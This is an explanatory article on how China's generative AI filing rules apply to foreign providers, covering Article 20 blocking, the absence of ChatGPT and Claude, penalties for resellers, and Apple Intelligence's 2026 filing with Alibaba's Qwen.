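# Foreign AI providers under China's generative AI filing regime: ChatGPT, Apple and offshore services

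## What does Chinese law require of an AI service that comes from abroad?

China requires companies to complete a government filing before they offer generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to its public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads the seven and runs the filing system through its provincial and city offices. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses telecom and internet businesses, also issued the Measures. In April 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of AI regulation by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, still listed the Measures among the rules that companies must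 follow.

The rules for a foreign company depend largely on whether it offers its service from abroad or through a business in China. Article 20 of the Measures provides for cutting off services that people in China reach from abroad, as they would ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. A foreign company that sets up a business in China can file as a Chinese company does, subject to the rules on foreign investment. No offshore service is known to have completed the filing, whereas Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed it in July 2026.

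### Whom the Measures cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to generative AI used "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC", in the English translation that AGORA reproduces in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). This definition does not depend on the provider's nationality or the location of its computers. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public fall outside the Measures. This exclusion was new in the final text. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, another Han Kun commentary, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) thought it would relieve the many businesses that wanted AI only to make their own staff more efficient.

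Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through "programmable interfaces". An application programming interface lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive the answers. A small firm that builds a chatbot this way counts as a provider even if it doesn't own a model.

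The Measures do not say who counts as "the public". 解 and 赵 (2023) interpret the term broadly in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis of the filing rules. In their view, selling to business customers does not by itself keep a company outside the Measures, because a customer may offer the product to the public, for instance as a customer-service bot. The Measures may also cover a test version with enough users, or a компany that "wraps" somebody else's AI product and offers it under a new name.

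### Filing and registration

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, according to 解 and 赵, a service may meet this test if it is open to unspecified users or lets people comment and post. The requirement may therefore extend beyond social networks and news services to almost any consumer chatbot.

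"Filing" (*bei'an*) here means the procedure that officials have built on this article specifically for generative services. The company applies to the internet office of its province. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city guide for applicants, sets out the steps. The company collects a form, assesses its own service and submits a security assessment report, along with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without its added content filters, so that officials can examine the model without them. The provincial office reviews the papers, runs its own security tests and passes the case to the CAC, which reviews it again and either issues a filing number or makes the company apply again. Registration (*dengji*) is a simpler procedure for an app that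 directly calls an already filed model. Local offices handle it, and the applicant needs no security assessment report.

The tests have a strong political element. The reference methods are in GB/T 45654, a national standard that supports the filing work and has been in force since 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, 2025). It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions drawn from a second bank, which contains questions it should refuse. A third bank contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these,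 so a foreign developer could not pass by making it refuse every question that touches on China.

Many companies do pass. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, puts the cumulative total at 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. The pace has quickened, with 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026 against 446 in the whole of 2025. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), a report from the regulatory news service MLex. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 more filings in January and February, for a total of 796. September and October added 133.

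English-language counts are easy to misread because translators use "registered" for both procedures. The 439 services in the headline of MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) had completed the full filing by 30 June 2025. The same report uses "recorded" for the 233 apps that had gone through what Chinese officials call registration.

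### Article 20, phrase by phrase

Article 20 concerns generative AI services "provided from outside the [mainland] PRC". The Chinese word for "outside", *jingwai*, covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, according to a translator's note in the English edition of the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). A chatbot run from Hong Kong for users in Shenzhen is therefore an offshore service.

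The trigger is that the service does "not meet the requirements of laws, administrative regulations, or these Measures". This threshold is low, because nobody has to show that the chatbot produced a forbidden answer or harmed a user. If the Measures require an offshore provider to file, failing to file is enough to meet it.

Under Article 20, the "state internet information department", which is the CAC at national level, "shall notify the relevant organs", but the article does not name these organs. They are most likely the telecom and police authorities, because the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) has the CAC plan and coordinate while those authorities act within their own fields. MIIT has authority over network operators, so it is the obvious recipient of an order to block a website. Article 20 gives the company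 abroad no notice, no hearing and no period in which to put things right.

The last element is the remedy, "technical measures and other necessary measures to address it". Duan and colleagues read the technical measures as blocking access to the overseas website or app. The Measures do not list or limit the "other necessary measures". The wording would cover pressure on companies inside China that carry the service, such as app stores. Apple removed ChatGPT-related apps from its Chinese store two weeks before the Measures took effect, though it cited an earlier set of rules.

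The phrase about measures comes almost unchanged from the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 June 2017 and available in English as DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). Under Article 50 of the 2017 text, when prohibited information comes from outside the mainland, the authorities notify the relevant bodies to take technical and other necessary measures to block its transmission. This is a legal basis for the filtering of foreign websites known as the Great Firewall. Article 20 extends this mechanism from information to services, and officials can use it when a provider fails to meet a procedural requirement, without having to identify prohibited content as they must under Article 50. Article 20 also uses the verb "address" instead of "block", which could mean something milder than blocking or something additional to it.

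The CAC's public draft of April 2023 had no provision on offshore services, as the Library of Congress noted in *China*, a legal bulletin of July 2023. Article 20 of that draft set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about 13,920 US dollars) for breaches of the rules. The final text dropped that fine, and its Article 20 is the offshore provision, which sets no fine of its own.

Article 20 also does not forbid people in China to use offshore services. Elsewhere, the Measures allow users to complain to regulators and require providers to stop illegal use, but no article makes it an offence to use a foreign chatbot. Chinese rules on virtual private networks, which people use to get around blocking, are a separate body of law. Article 20 also provides no way for a company abroad to comply. The filing procedure starts at the internet office of the applicant's own province, and a company based only abroad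 has no such office to apply to.

### How far the Measures bind a company abroad

Lawyers have read this combination differently, even within one firm. In July 2023 Duan and colleagues said they "tend to believe" that Article 20 mainly aims to keep non-compliant foreign services away from the mainland public. On that view, what matters is whether the authorities choose to block a service. Five weeks later 解 and 赵 went further. They read Article 20 to mean that the Measures, including the filing and security assessment requirements, apply equally to offshore products offered to the mainland public.

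The wording favours the broader reading, that the Measures apply to offshore services. Article 2 defines their scope by a service's audience, and Article 20 refers to offshore services that fail to meet "these Measures", which would make little sense if the Measures did not apply to them. But offshore companies have no office to file with and face no fine, so in practice both readings leave them with much the same choice of staying out of China or risking a block.

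Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 could add to that risk by widening the liability of parties overseas. The relevant article previously concerned harm to critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banking networks. According to an update from the Law Library of Congress (Zhang, 2026), it now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and the authorities may impose sanctions when the consequences are grave. The American law firm Latham & Watkins mentions frozen assets as a possible sanction and expects that enforcement against offshore organisations could increase. It also holds that the law otherwise regulates only activity on networks physically inside China. An unfiled chatbot that answers homework questions seems unlikely to have consequences grave enough for sanctions.

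A January 2026 draft law on cybercrime, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (NPC Observer, 2026), would expressly apply to organisations abroad that serve users in the mainland, if they break that law and harm national security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations. The draft contains no general duty to file AI services, but it would make the foreign organisation itself legally liable, which Article 20 does not do.

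### Setting up in China, and the question of whose model

A foreign company that wants to file can invest in a business inside China, though limits on foreign ownership can keep it out of some lines of business. Article 23 of the Measures applies the ordinary foreign investment laws to such investment and requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws. When the Measures appeared, Duan and colleagues found no licence or ownership limit specific to generative AI. The limits applied to sectors in which a company might use it, including online video, internet culture and "value-added telecommunications", a category that covers many commercial internet services. The general telecom rules at that time capped foreign ownership of value-added businesses at 50 percent, with exceptions. In 2024 MIIT began to lift the cap for some services in a few pilot areas.

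The other constraint is on the model underneath the service. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that sets out what a provider's security assessment must cover. Under section 6, a provider that builds on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) must use one "that has been filed with the main oversight department". No offshore model was on the filed list, so foreign companies could not use the simplest route into the market, which is to let a Chinese partner build on their model.

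GB/T 45654, the 2025 national standard that grew out of this document, drops the requirement for a filed foundation model. Its chapter on model safety covers training, output, monitoring, updates and the separation of computing environments, and no clause in the State Administration for Market Regulation's text imposes the requirement. The standard only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use. It also drops the 2024 document's ban on using information blocked in China as training data, which would have been a problem for any model trained on the open web.

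The standard no longer requires Chinese companies to build on a filed model, but the rule survives as a condition of registration, the easier procedure, which is open only to apps that call a filed model. A company that builds on an unfiled model would have to take its service through the full filing and persuade two levels of regulator to accept it. The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires apps already on the market to display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. Article 7 of the Measures separately requires foundation models to come from "lawful sources", but does not define the term.

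### One chatbot in three settings

Suppose a company in California with no office in China runs a chatbot on its own servers and lets people in Shanghai sign up. Article 2 covers the service because it serves the mainland public. On the broader reading, Article 17 also requires the company to file, but it has no provincial office to file with. Under Article 20, the CAC can have the service blocked without first contacting the company. The Measures do not provide for a fine in that case, and the people in Shanghai commit no offence under them by signing up.

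A Shanghai start-up that buys access to the same model through its API and sells a chatbot to the public under its own brand is a provider under Article 22, and the Chinese authorities can reach it. It cannot register, because the model behind its product has no filing. A full filing would require it to submit the California model to testing. Article 19 also obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms when regulators ask, which a reseller could hardly do without the Californian company's help. If the start-up launches anyway, Article 21 subjects it to penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and related statutes. Where those laws don't cover the breach, regulators can issue a warning, public criticism or an order to correct it, and suspend the service if the start-up refuses or the case is serious. Duan and colleagues also distinguished between blocking the foreign service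 and punishing the domestic company that embeds it.

Finally, a multinational might give the chatbot only to its own employees in Shanghai, for drafting and translation. Article 2 leaves this use outside the Measures, so the multinational has nothing to file. But a network-level block on the Californian service would still cut off those employees, unless the company had another lawful connection to it. The exemption also covers only internal use. If the multinational puts the same chatbot on its Chinese website to answer customers' questions, it is probably serving the public and would then need a filing or a registration.

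## Why are ChatGPT and other Western models unavailable in mainland China?

ChatGPT was already unavailable in mainland China when the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. OpenAI excluded the country when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* (2023). Chinese regulators reportedly began to act against the chatbot about three months later. OpenAI and the Chinese authorities have since tightened their restrictions, and the authorities have also pressured businesses that could give users access to ChatGPT, such as app stores and resellers.

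### The companies' own restrictions

China is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Neither are North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Until mid-2024, OpenAI only partly enforced this policy, and developers in China could still connect to its models through the API and build products on them.

In June 2024 OpenAI sent these developers memos about a coming block, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as enforcing an existing policy. The block began on 9 July. It also covered Hong Kong and Macao, according to Feng's South China Morning Post article *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said only that the company was taking "additional steps" against traffic from regions it does not support. OpenAI gave no specific reason for the block, according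 to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

In July 2026, after the Financial Times asked about Chinese customers, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to the Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, includes what OpenAI and Google each told the newspaper.

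OpenAI said that it gives no direct access to its models in China. It does serve companies with Chinese owners or managers in other places where it can monitor compliance and detect "distillation", or training a competing model on another model's answers. In June 2026 it cut off API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it informed the US authorities.

Google said that its AI products operate in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI, by contrast, included Hong Kong in its 2024 block. Google also conceded that geographical limits alone are ineffective because users can easily get around them.

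Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has the strictest policy of the three. It opened Claude to the public on 11 July 2023, at first only in the United States and Britain, and has never extended the service to mainland China, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026). In September 2025 it began to exclude companies by ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) excludes any organisation subject to control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, including companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba can therefore buy from OpenAI or Google but not from Anthropic.

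Anthropic cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" for its regional limits in general, but focused on security. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also said Chinese-owned subsidiaries might use Claude to build applications that ultimately serve the military, or distil it to improve Chinese models. None of these reasons concerns the filing regime, and a Chinese filing would not remove them.

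Enforcement has grown stricter in 2026. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April and stepped up detection in July. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) linked the July measures to reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Under an updated policy that took effect on 12 November, people and businesses in unsupported regions are ineligible, as are overseas companies controlled from those regions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*).

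The policy does not depend on nationality, but users with Chinese passports have described inconsistent results. One passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept their access.

Anthropic's listing documents give some idea of the scale of its enforcement. According to 袁, 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly 1.65 to 2.31 billion US dollars out of about 33 billion. The company closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year and, after 398,000 appeals, reversed about 42,000 of those closures. These figures cover breaches of every kind in every country, so they do not show how much of the revenue came from China.

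The companies have largely chosen these restrictions themselves. Experts told the Financial Times that US export law does not generally forbid selling advanced AI services, even to the firms on the Pentagon's list, though Washington has restricted access to some of the newest models.

### Blocking, and the instructions of February 2023

China's own blocking of ChatGPT is harder to date. GZERO Media wrote in July 2024 that China had "long blocked" ChatGPT, but didn't say since when. Users in China may not be able to tell whether OpenAI is refusing them service or Chinese networks are blocking the site. The legal power to block it comes from the Cybersecurity Law, which predates ChatGPT.

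No publicly known case cites Article 20 of the Measures. This is only weak evidence that regulators have never used the article, because it does not require them to publish their decisions. Officials could also block a site under the Cybersecurity Law without mentioning the Measures.

In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent, which owns the messaging and payment app WeChat, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. This was the first reported Chinese action against ChatGPT. The instruction covered both direct and third-party access, according to Tech Wire Asia. Technology companies would also have to report to regulators before launching similar services. ThePrint, relaying the Nikkei report, linked these steps to alarm in Beijing over the chatbot's uncensored answers. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper,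 had warned that week that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation.

These reports rest on Nikkei's sources, not a published order, but events on WeChat fit them. Dozens of WeChat accounts were offering ChatGPT to mainland users through the API. In *ChatGPT ban*, Feng checked several of them that month and found four that no longer offered the service. WeChat had suspended one, ChatGPTRobot, for "violating relevant laws and regulations", without naming the laws. Two others told users that access had become unavailable and sent them to new accounts, which still worked. One operator whose service was still running said that regulators had asked the operators not to speak to the media.

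The Interim Measures cannot have been the legal basis for any of this, because even the draft came two months later.

### Apple's removal of ChatGPT apps

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its China App Store. Shen reported the count in the South China Morning Post article *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, citing Qimai, a Chinese firm that tracks app stores. The Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 put the number at nearly 100 and the date at 31 July, but do not name the store operator. One of the removed apps, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid apps in the Chinese store.

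Apple told developers that the apps included "content that is illegal in China". The government had been tightening its rules on generative AI and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Apple also wrote that such services needed permits to operate in China, including a licence from MIIT. According to Gizmodo, Apple told the developer of OpenCat, one of the removed apps, that the app was "associated with ChatGPT", which lacked the necessary permit.

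Apple referred developers to the deep synthesis provisions, which had applied since January 2023, rather than the Interim Measures, which were not yet in force. It advised developers who wanted to return to the Chinese store to consult professionals about compliance.

It is less clear how far Apple acted on direct orders. TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) quoted the notice as stating that the removal was "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". But Apple began its finding about OpenCat with "Based on our review", which suggests that its own staff decided which apps fell under the rules. Officials may have given a general instruction and left Apple to apply it.

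Apple also removed a Chinese chatbot, iFlytek's Spark, which had launched with much publicity on 29 June. Spark was back in the store the morning after its removal, and iFlytek told investors that it had updated the app. Pandaily's *Multiple AIGC Applications Have Been Removed from the Apple Store in China* offered another explanation for the removals, that the apps fell short in how they collected and used data. This fits Spark's quick return better than a missing licence does, because a company can change an app's data practices in an update but is unlikely to obtain a ministry licence overnight.

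The developers of ChatGPT-based apps had no such remedy. Zhenlu Zuo, who worked on OpenCat, posted a screenshot of Apple's notice on X. Updating OpenCat could not have solved the problem Apple had identified, because it was ChatGPT that lacked the permit. Zuo would have had to replace the model or wait for OpenAI to obtain approval in a country it did not serve.

### A filing rule for apps of every kind

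On 4 August 2023, three days after the removals, MIIT issued a separate notice requiring mobile apps to file with it. Winston & Strawn's *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023) advised companies to treat the filing as close to an approval procedure. The requirement covers all kinds of apps, from games to banking, and does not involve testing an AI model's answers. An AI app may therefore need both this filing and the one under the Interim Measures.

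App operators file through an app store or an internet service provider. Existing apps had from September 2023 until the end of March 2024 to file, and new apps had to file before launching, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. After that period the authorities could penalise businesses that hosted unfiled apps, so the stores had their own reason to check that apps had filed. The notice also covers some apps in stores outside China, if the apps target Chinese users and those users can download them, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2023). WeChat applied the same deadline to "mini-programs", the small apps that run inside it. WeChat had been the main channel for ChatGPT resellers early in 2023, so the rule made it harder for resellers to use WeChat again.

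### Penalties for resellers

Since the Measures took effect, local offices of the CAC have punished Chinese businesses that offered ChatGPT to the public. The best-documented case is from Chongqing, a large city in the south-west. In July 2024 the CAC's office there named the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites. According to the regulator's statement, reported by Feng, the studio had provided ChatGPT services "without going through a safety assessment". Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately.

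The studio's offence was therefore procedural and did not depend on what ChatGPT had told its users. Feng's account does not mention Article 20, and the CAC did not need it to act against a business in its own city.

The same office's report for the first half of 2024 covered four penalised AI providers, possibly including the studio. Three had illegally offered generative AI services and the fourth had spread illegal content, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024). They were penalised under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law.

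Other authorities have used other laws. In February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices business conduct, announced a fine of 62,692.70 yuan (9,034 US dollars) against Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology, which had run a paid WeChat service that posed as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT. The regulator acted under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. It objected to the deception, and would have objected equally to a fake version of a filed Chinese chatbot. The same crackdown covered companies that had posed as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

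"Relay stations", which sell access to many Chinese and foreign models through a single connection, have grown popular among people in China who get round the restrictions. In May 2026 the operator of one relay station announced that the service was closing. Police had detained the operator for 37 days in a Shanghai criminal case over illegally obtaining access to models, according to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). The operator was out on bail and expected a conviction.

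On 8 June 2026, the Ministry of State Security issued a public warning about relay stations, which 新华网, the state news agency's website, carried as *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). The ministry warned that some operators sell users' data, pass off weak models as strong ones, plant malicious code or send data abroad without the required assessment. It did not tell the public to avoid foreign models, and it acknowledged that relay stations were filling a gap in the market. It advised people to choose authorised platforms with an official connection to the model. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) points out that neither Claude nor OpenAI's GPT models officially support users in mainland China, so people there cannot follow the ministry's advice for these models.

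### What is still available

The clearest lawful way for a Chinese company to use OpenAI's or Google's models is through a business outside the mainland. This does not give the mainland public access, because a product for mainland customers would need a filing and might also breach the supplier's terms.

Chinese firms could also reach Western models through large cloud companies that resell them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* listed Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, among the channels Chinese firms had allegedly used to reach Claude. Anthropic treats such access as a breach of its rules, so this was a gap in enforcement, not an official offer. It is unclear whether Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models to businesses in mainland China in 2026.

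Developers of downloadable models publish the trained model itself, so a company in Shanghai can run a copy on its own machines. The developer can't cut off access to that copy by closing an account or blocking traffic. The company may use the copy internally without a filing, but a public chatbot built on it would need a full filing.

### Did China ban ChatGPT?

News reports often describe ChatGPT as banned on the mainland. According to a caption in Feng's 2024 article, its use there "remains prohibited under existing regulations". That is accurate for businesses that offer ChatGPT to the public without a filing, but the Interim Measures do not make using it an offence. Chinese state media have instead presented its absence as OpenAI's decision. When the API block began, Zhang wrote in the China Daily article *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (2024) that OpenAI had "actually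 exited" the mainland market. This account omits the Chinese blocking, the instructions to Tencent and Ant, and the penalties for resellers.

Neither OpenAI nor the Chinese government could make ChatGPT available in mainland China by changing its own policy alone. If OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, ChatGPT would still have no filing, and the CAC could have it blocked under Article 20. OpenAI would still refuse mainland users even if China lifted every block and dropped the filing requirement.

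Apple's removal of apps that lacked a Chinese permit in 2023 was close to a ban, because the developers wanted to serve Chinese users. "Ban" is a poor description of Claude's absence, because Anthropic has never offered Claude in the mainland and refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies even in Singapore, where the Measures do not apply.

OpenAI stayed out of mainland China in 2022, before any reported Chinese action against ChatGPT, and has not given a public explanation that settles why. It may have expected that Chinese regulators would never accept a chatbot that answered political questions freely, in which case Chinese censorship was part of the reason for OpenAI's own restriction. It may equally have been thinking of security or American politics.

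## How did Apple Intelligence get through the filing process?

Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 with ChatGPT built in for requests that Apple's own models could not handle well. It could not offer that version in mainland China, where OpenAI provides no service and ChatGPT has no filing. Apple took a little over two years to complete a filing for a version without ChatGPT, and as of 8 December 2026 it had not released that version to the public in the mainland.

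### The search for a Chinese partner

In September 2024, Apple (2024) scheduled the first American release of Apple Intelligence for the following month and promised a Chinese-language version in 2025. Apple also told mainland customers on its online store that any iPhone 16 they had already bought would get the features once Apple Intelligence launched there, TechNode (2024) reported. Apple was therefore selling phones in China partly on features it did not yet have permission to provide. Apple Intelligence gained Chinese support in the iOS 18.4 update of spring 2025, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, but mainland users still could not turn it on.

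In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that a foreign company seeking approval for its own model without a Chinese partner would face a long and difficult process. Apple was already looking for a partner. AppleInsider reported that a deal with Baidu, the Chinese search company, faltered in December 2024 over technical problems and disagreements about privacy. Two months later The Information, a technology news site, reported that Apple had also considered Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

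Alibaba was the first of the companies to confirm a deal. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI to support Apple Intelligence in China, according to iTiger's *Apple (AAPL.US) Feedback Form Leak Suggests Apple Intelligence May Soon Launch*. Apple did not formally announce the partnership until October 2026, so for twenty months most public information about Alibaba's role came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported, according to BGR, that Apple's own models would still run on the device and that Alibaba would "censor and filter AI output" to satisfy the government. Baidu would handle search and Visual Intelligence, which identifies what the phone's camera sees.

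### Missed dates and an accidental launch

Reporters expected the mainland version in May 2025 with iOS 18.5. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, then moved his forecast to iOS 18.6, according to PhoneArena's *The Apple Intelligence China problem just got more complicated*, but that update also shipped without it. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025) attributed the delay to the trade dispute between the United States and China and expressed hope that a truce would help Apple with the regulators. In late November 2025, no Apple Intelligence features were available in China.

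The trade explanation is plausible, but neither Apple nor the CAC has confirmed it. The CAC was also dealing with a new kind of service and did not clear any phone maker's on-device AI under this heading until July 2026.

On 30 and 31 March 2026, Apple Intelligence started working on some mainland iPhones. Apple blamed a software glitch, said this was not an official launch and gave no date for one, City News Service reported from Shanghai. Gurman had already suspected an accident, because he thought Apple would not launch such a feature in a major market without an announcement or in the middle of the night local time. The version that appeared also seemed to rely on Google's reverse image search. China blocks Google, so Apple had probably made its international version available by mistake. Some web pages date this episode to July, apparently confusing it with the filing.

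### What the July filing covered

Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), a company incorporated in China, completed the filing on 8 July 2026. The CAC announced it a week later in a notice that 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduced. The notice covers seven on-device services for phones, lists "Apple智能" (Apple Intelligence) first, and cites the Interim Measures as the legal basis. The other six services belong to Samsung and five Chinese phone makers. According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), the CAC had never before cleared AI models tailored to smartphones.

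Apple completed the full filing and received its own number, separate from that of Alibaba's Qwen, although MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) called Apple's and Samsung's services "registered".

That number is Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, according to *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and the first eight digits look like a date, 16 June 2025. If Apple's case entered the system then, the review took almost thirteen months, and Apple was waiting on regulators for most of the time that reporters kept predicting a launch. This inference is only likely, because the CAC has not explained the digits in this case.

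All seven companies cleared this step together, but the wait did not affect them equally. Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo had already put generative AI on their phones by then, as ChannelNews noted in *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*, while Apple had held its features back.

### Why Apple also needed permits for its phones

The filing cleared Apple Intelligence as a service to the public. Any phone that connects to China's networks also needs a network access permit, which MIIT issues for each phone model. The iPhones on sale already had permits, but these did not mention AI models. Apple had to have them reissued before it could launch the service, so ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) described the July decision as only an initial clearance.

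On 29 September, MIIT replaced the permit for the mainland iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, according to 澎湃新闻. The change appeared in the ministry's public records on 14 October. The new permit lists the filing numbers of three models that the phone carries: Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models, Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen's Chinese name) and Tongyi Wanxiang, which generates images. The South China Morning Post reported that the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones had received similar permits.

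Alibaba had filed both models long before MIIT issued its permits, and their filing numbers contain the years 2023 and 2024. The permits connected those existing filings to particular Apple phones, though news reports presented this as China's approval of Alibaba's models for the iPhone.

Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, told reporters in Shanghai on 15 October that Apple had received approval. The formal announcement followed on 31 October, Beijing time. Developers could test the features from 4 November, and Apple promised a public release in December with iOS 27.3.

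The July filing did not cover iPads or Macs. In its October announcement, Apple said other devices would have to wait for approvals, and on 9 November the filing was extended to tablets and laptops. An iPad with a mobile connection probably needs a new network permit as well, since it joins the same networks as a phone.

Apple gave developers a third test version of iOS 27.3 on 30 November, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026). On 8 December it issued a release candidate, the version that becomes final if testers find no serious fault. 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026) predicted a public release the following week.

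### How the mainland version works

Apple says its own generative models power Apple Intelligence in China. *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes two layers. The first is Apple's own models, which are adapted for mainland users and run on the phone. Among other things, they remove unwanted objects from photos and translate calls and messages. Apple says it neither stores nor can see the personal data involved.

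Qwen is the second layer and runs in Alibaba's cloud. Hüber, in *Qwen-Chatbot*, compared its role to the one ChatGPT has had in iOS since 2024. Apple names three places where people can use it:

- Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can pass a question to Qwen, including questions about a photo, a PDF or a presentation.
- Writing Tools can have Qwen compose a new text. Apple's own models rewrite, proofread and summarise text that the user has already written.
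- Visual Intelligence has an option to ask Qwen about whatever the camera sees.

Users decide whether to turn Qwen on, and Siri asks them before sending it a request. They can sign in with a Qwen account, which makes their requests also appear in the Qwen app, or with their Apple account, which lets them hide their email address from Alibaba. 爱范儿 learned that Apple uses several Qwen models and that these will change as Alibaba updates them.

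When the owner of a mainland iPhone wants to shorten an email, Apple's model does it on the phone. If the owner wants a new email written, Writing Tools can send the request to Qwen, and Alibaba's servers produce the text.

The mainland version applies to every iPhone bought in mainland China, wherever its owner later takes it. According to 爱范儿, it also applies to a phone bought abroad if the phone is in the mainland and either its Apple account has a mainland billing address or nobody has signed in to an account. A tourist with an American phone and Apple account would therefore keep the international version. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that the Chinese requirements would depend only on where the phone was bought, so Apple's final rules seem to be broader.

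### Alibaba's part in Apple's own model

In July 2026, Chinese companies still appeared likely to supply the main models. An unnamed source told Reuters that Alibaba was building the primary system and Baidu a smaller part, according to MacTrast's *Chinese Regulators Finally Approve Apple Intelligence*. Alibaba told Reuters that Qwen would provide text and image features on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset.

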